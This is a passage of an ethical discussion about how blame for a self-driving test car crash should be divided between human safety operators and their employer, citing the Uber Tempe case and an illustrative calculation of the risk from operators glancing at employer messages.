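The reply largely excuses an operator who daydreams. People usually notice only afterwards that their mind has wandered, so resolving to concentrate is not enough to prevent it. The operator may still be to blame for an earlier choice, such as staying up all night before a shift. Otherwise most of the responsibility belongs to the employer, which sets the length of the shift and decides whether anyone else is in the car. The Delft participants blamed operators about as much for a wandering mind as for a deliberate distraction, which was probably too harsh.

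The case for blaming the operator is strongest when the operator was watching something on a phone. Putting the phone away is easy, and no one has asked the operator to use it. Boredom makes the temptation easier to understand, and a company that knows its operators get bored should check on them, but the company's carelessness doesn't make the operator's choice any better. The operator and the company can both deserve a lot of blame, because moral blame, unlike damages, doesn't have to add up to a fixed total.

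The distinction between drifting and choosing puts the operator who answers in the same group as the viewer, because both look away deliberately. That seems wrong, since the viewer looks away for entertainment, while this operator is trying to meet two demands from the employer that no one can meet at once.

Pulling over would solve the problem, but an operator who must reply within a few minutes often doesn't have time to find a safe place to stop. Refusing is always physically possible, but the operator may be fired for it. Someone with savings and another job offer can take that risk much more easily than someone who supports a family on the wage. Complaining may be safer than refusing, and an operator who never complained has less of an excuse than one who was reprimanded for complaining.

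A job does not outweigh a pedestrian's life, so an operator who can see people near the road should ignore the message whatever the consequences. The harder case is a quick look on a road that seems empty, where the danger from any single look is very small. Suppose, for illustration, that one look in ten million kills somebody, and that each operator answers 20 messages a shift for 250 shifts a year:

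- one operator: 5,000 looks a year, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death;
- 254 operators, as many as Uber had in Tempe: 1.27 million looks a year, or about a 1 in 8 chance.

The operator would have to risk their wages to remove a small danger. The company could remove a danger about 250 times as large by holding its messages until the cars are parked, without anyone losing a job. It is therefore fair to expect much more of the company, even though the operator is the one who looks away. The operator still deserves some blame, because a road can seem empty when it isn't, and the pedestrian never agreed to the risk.

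An operator who agrees to watch the road takes on a duty to the people on it, but that agreement does not entitle the employer to make the duty harder to perform. The job may also change after the operator accepts it, as Vasquez's did when Uber removed the second operator.
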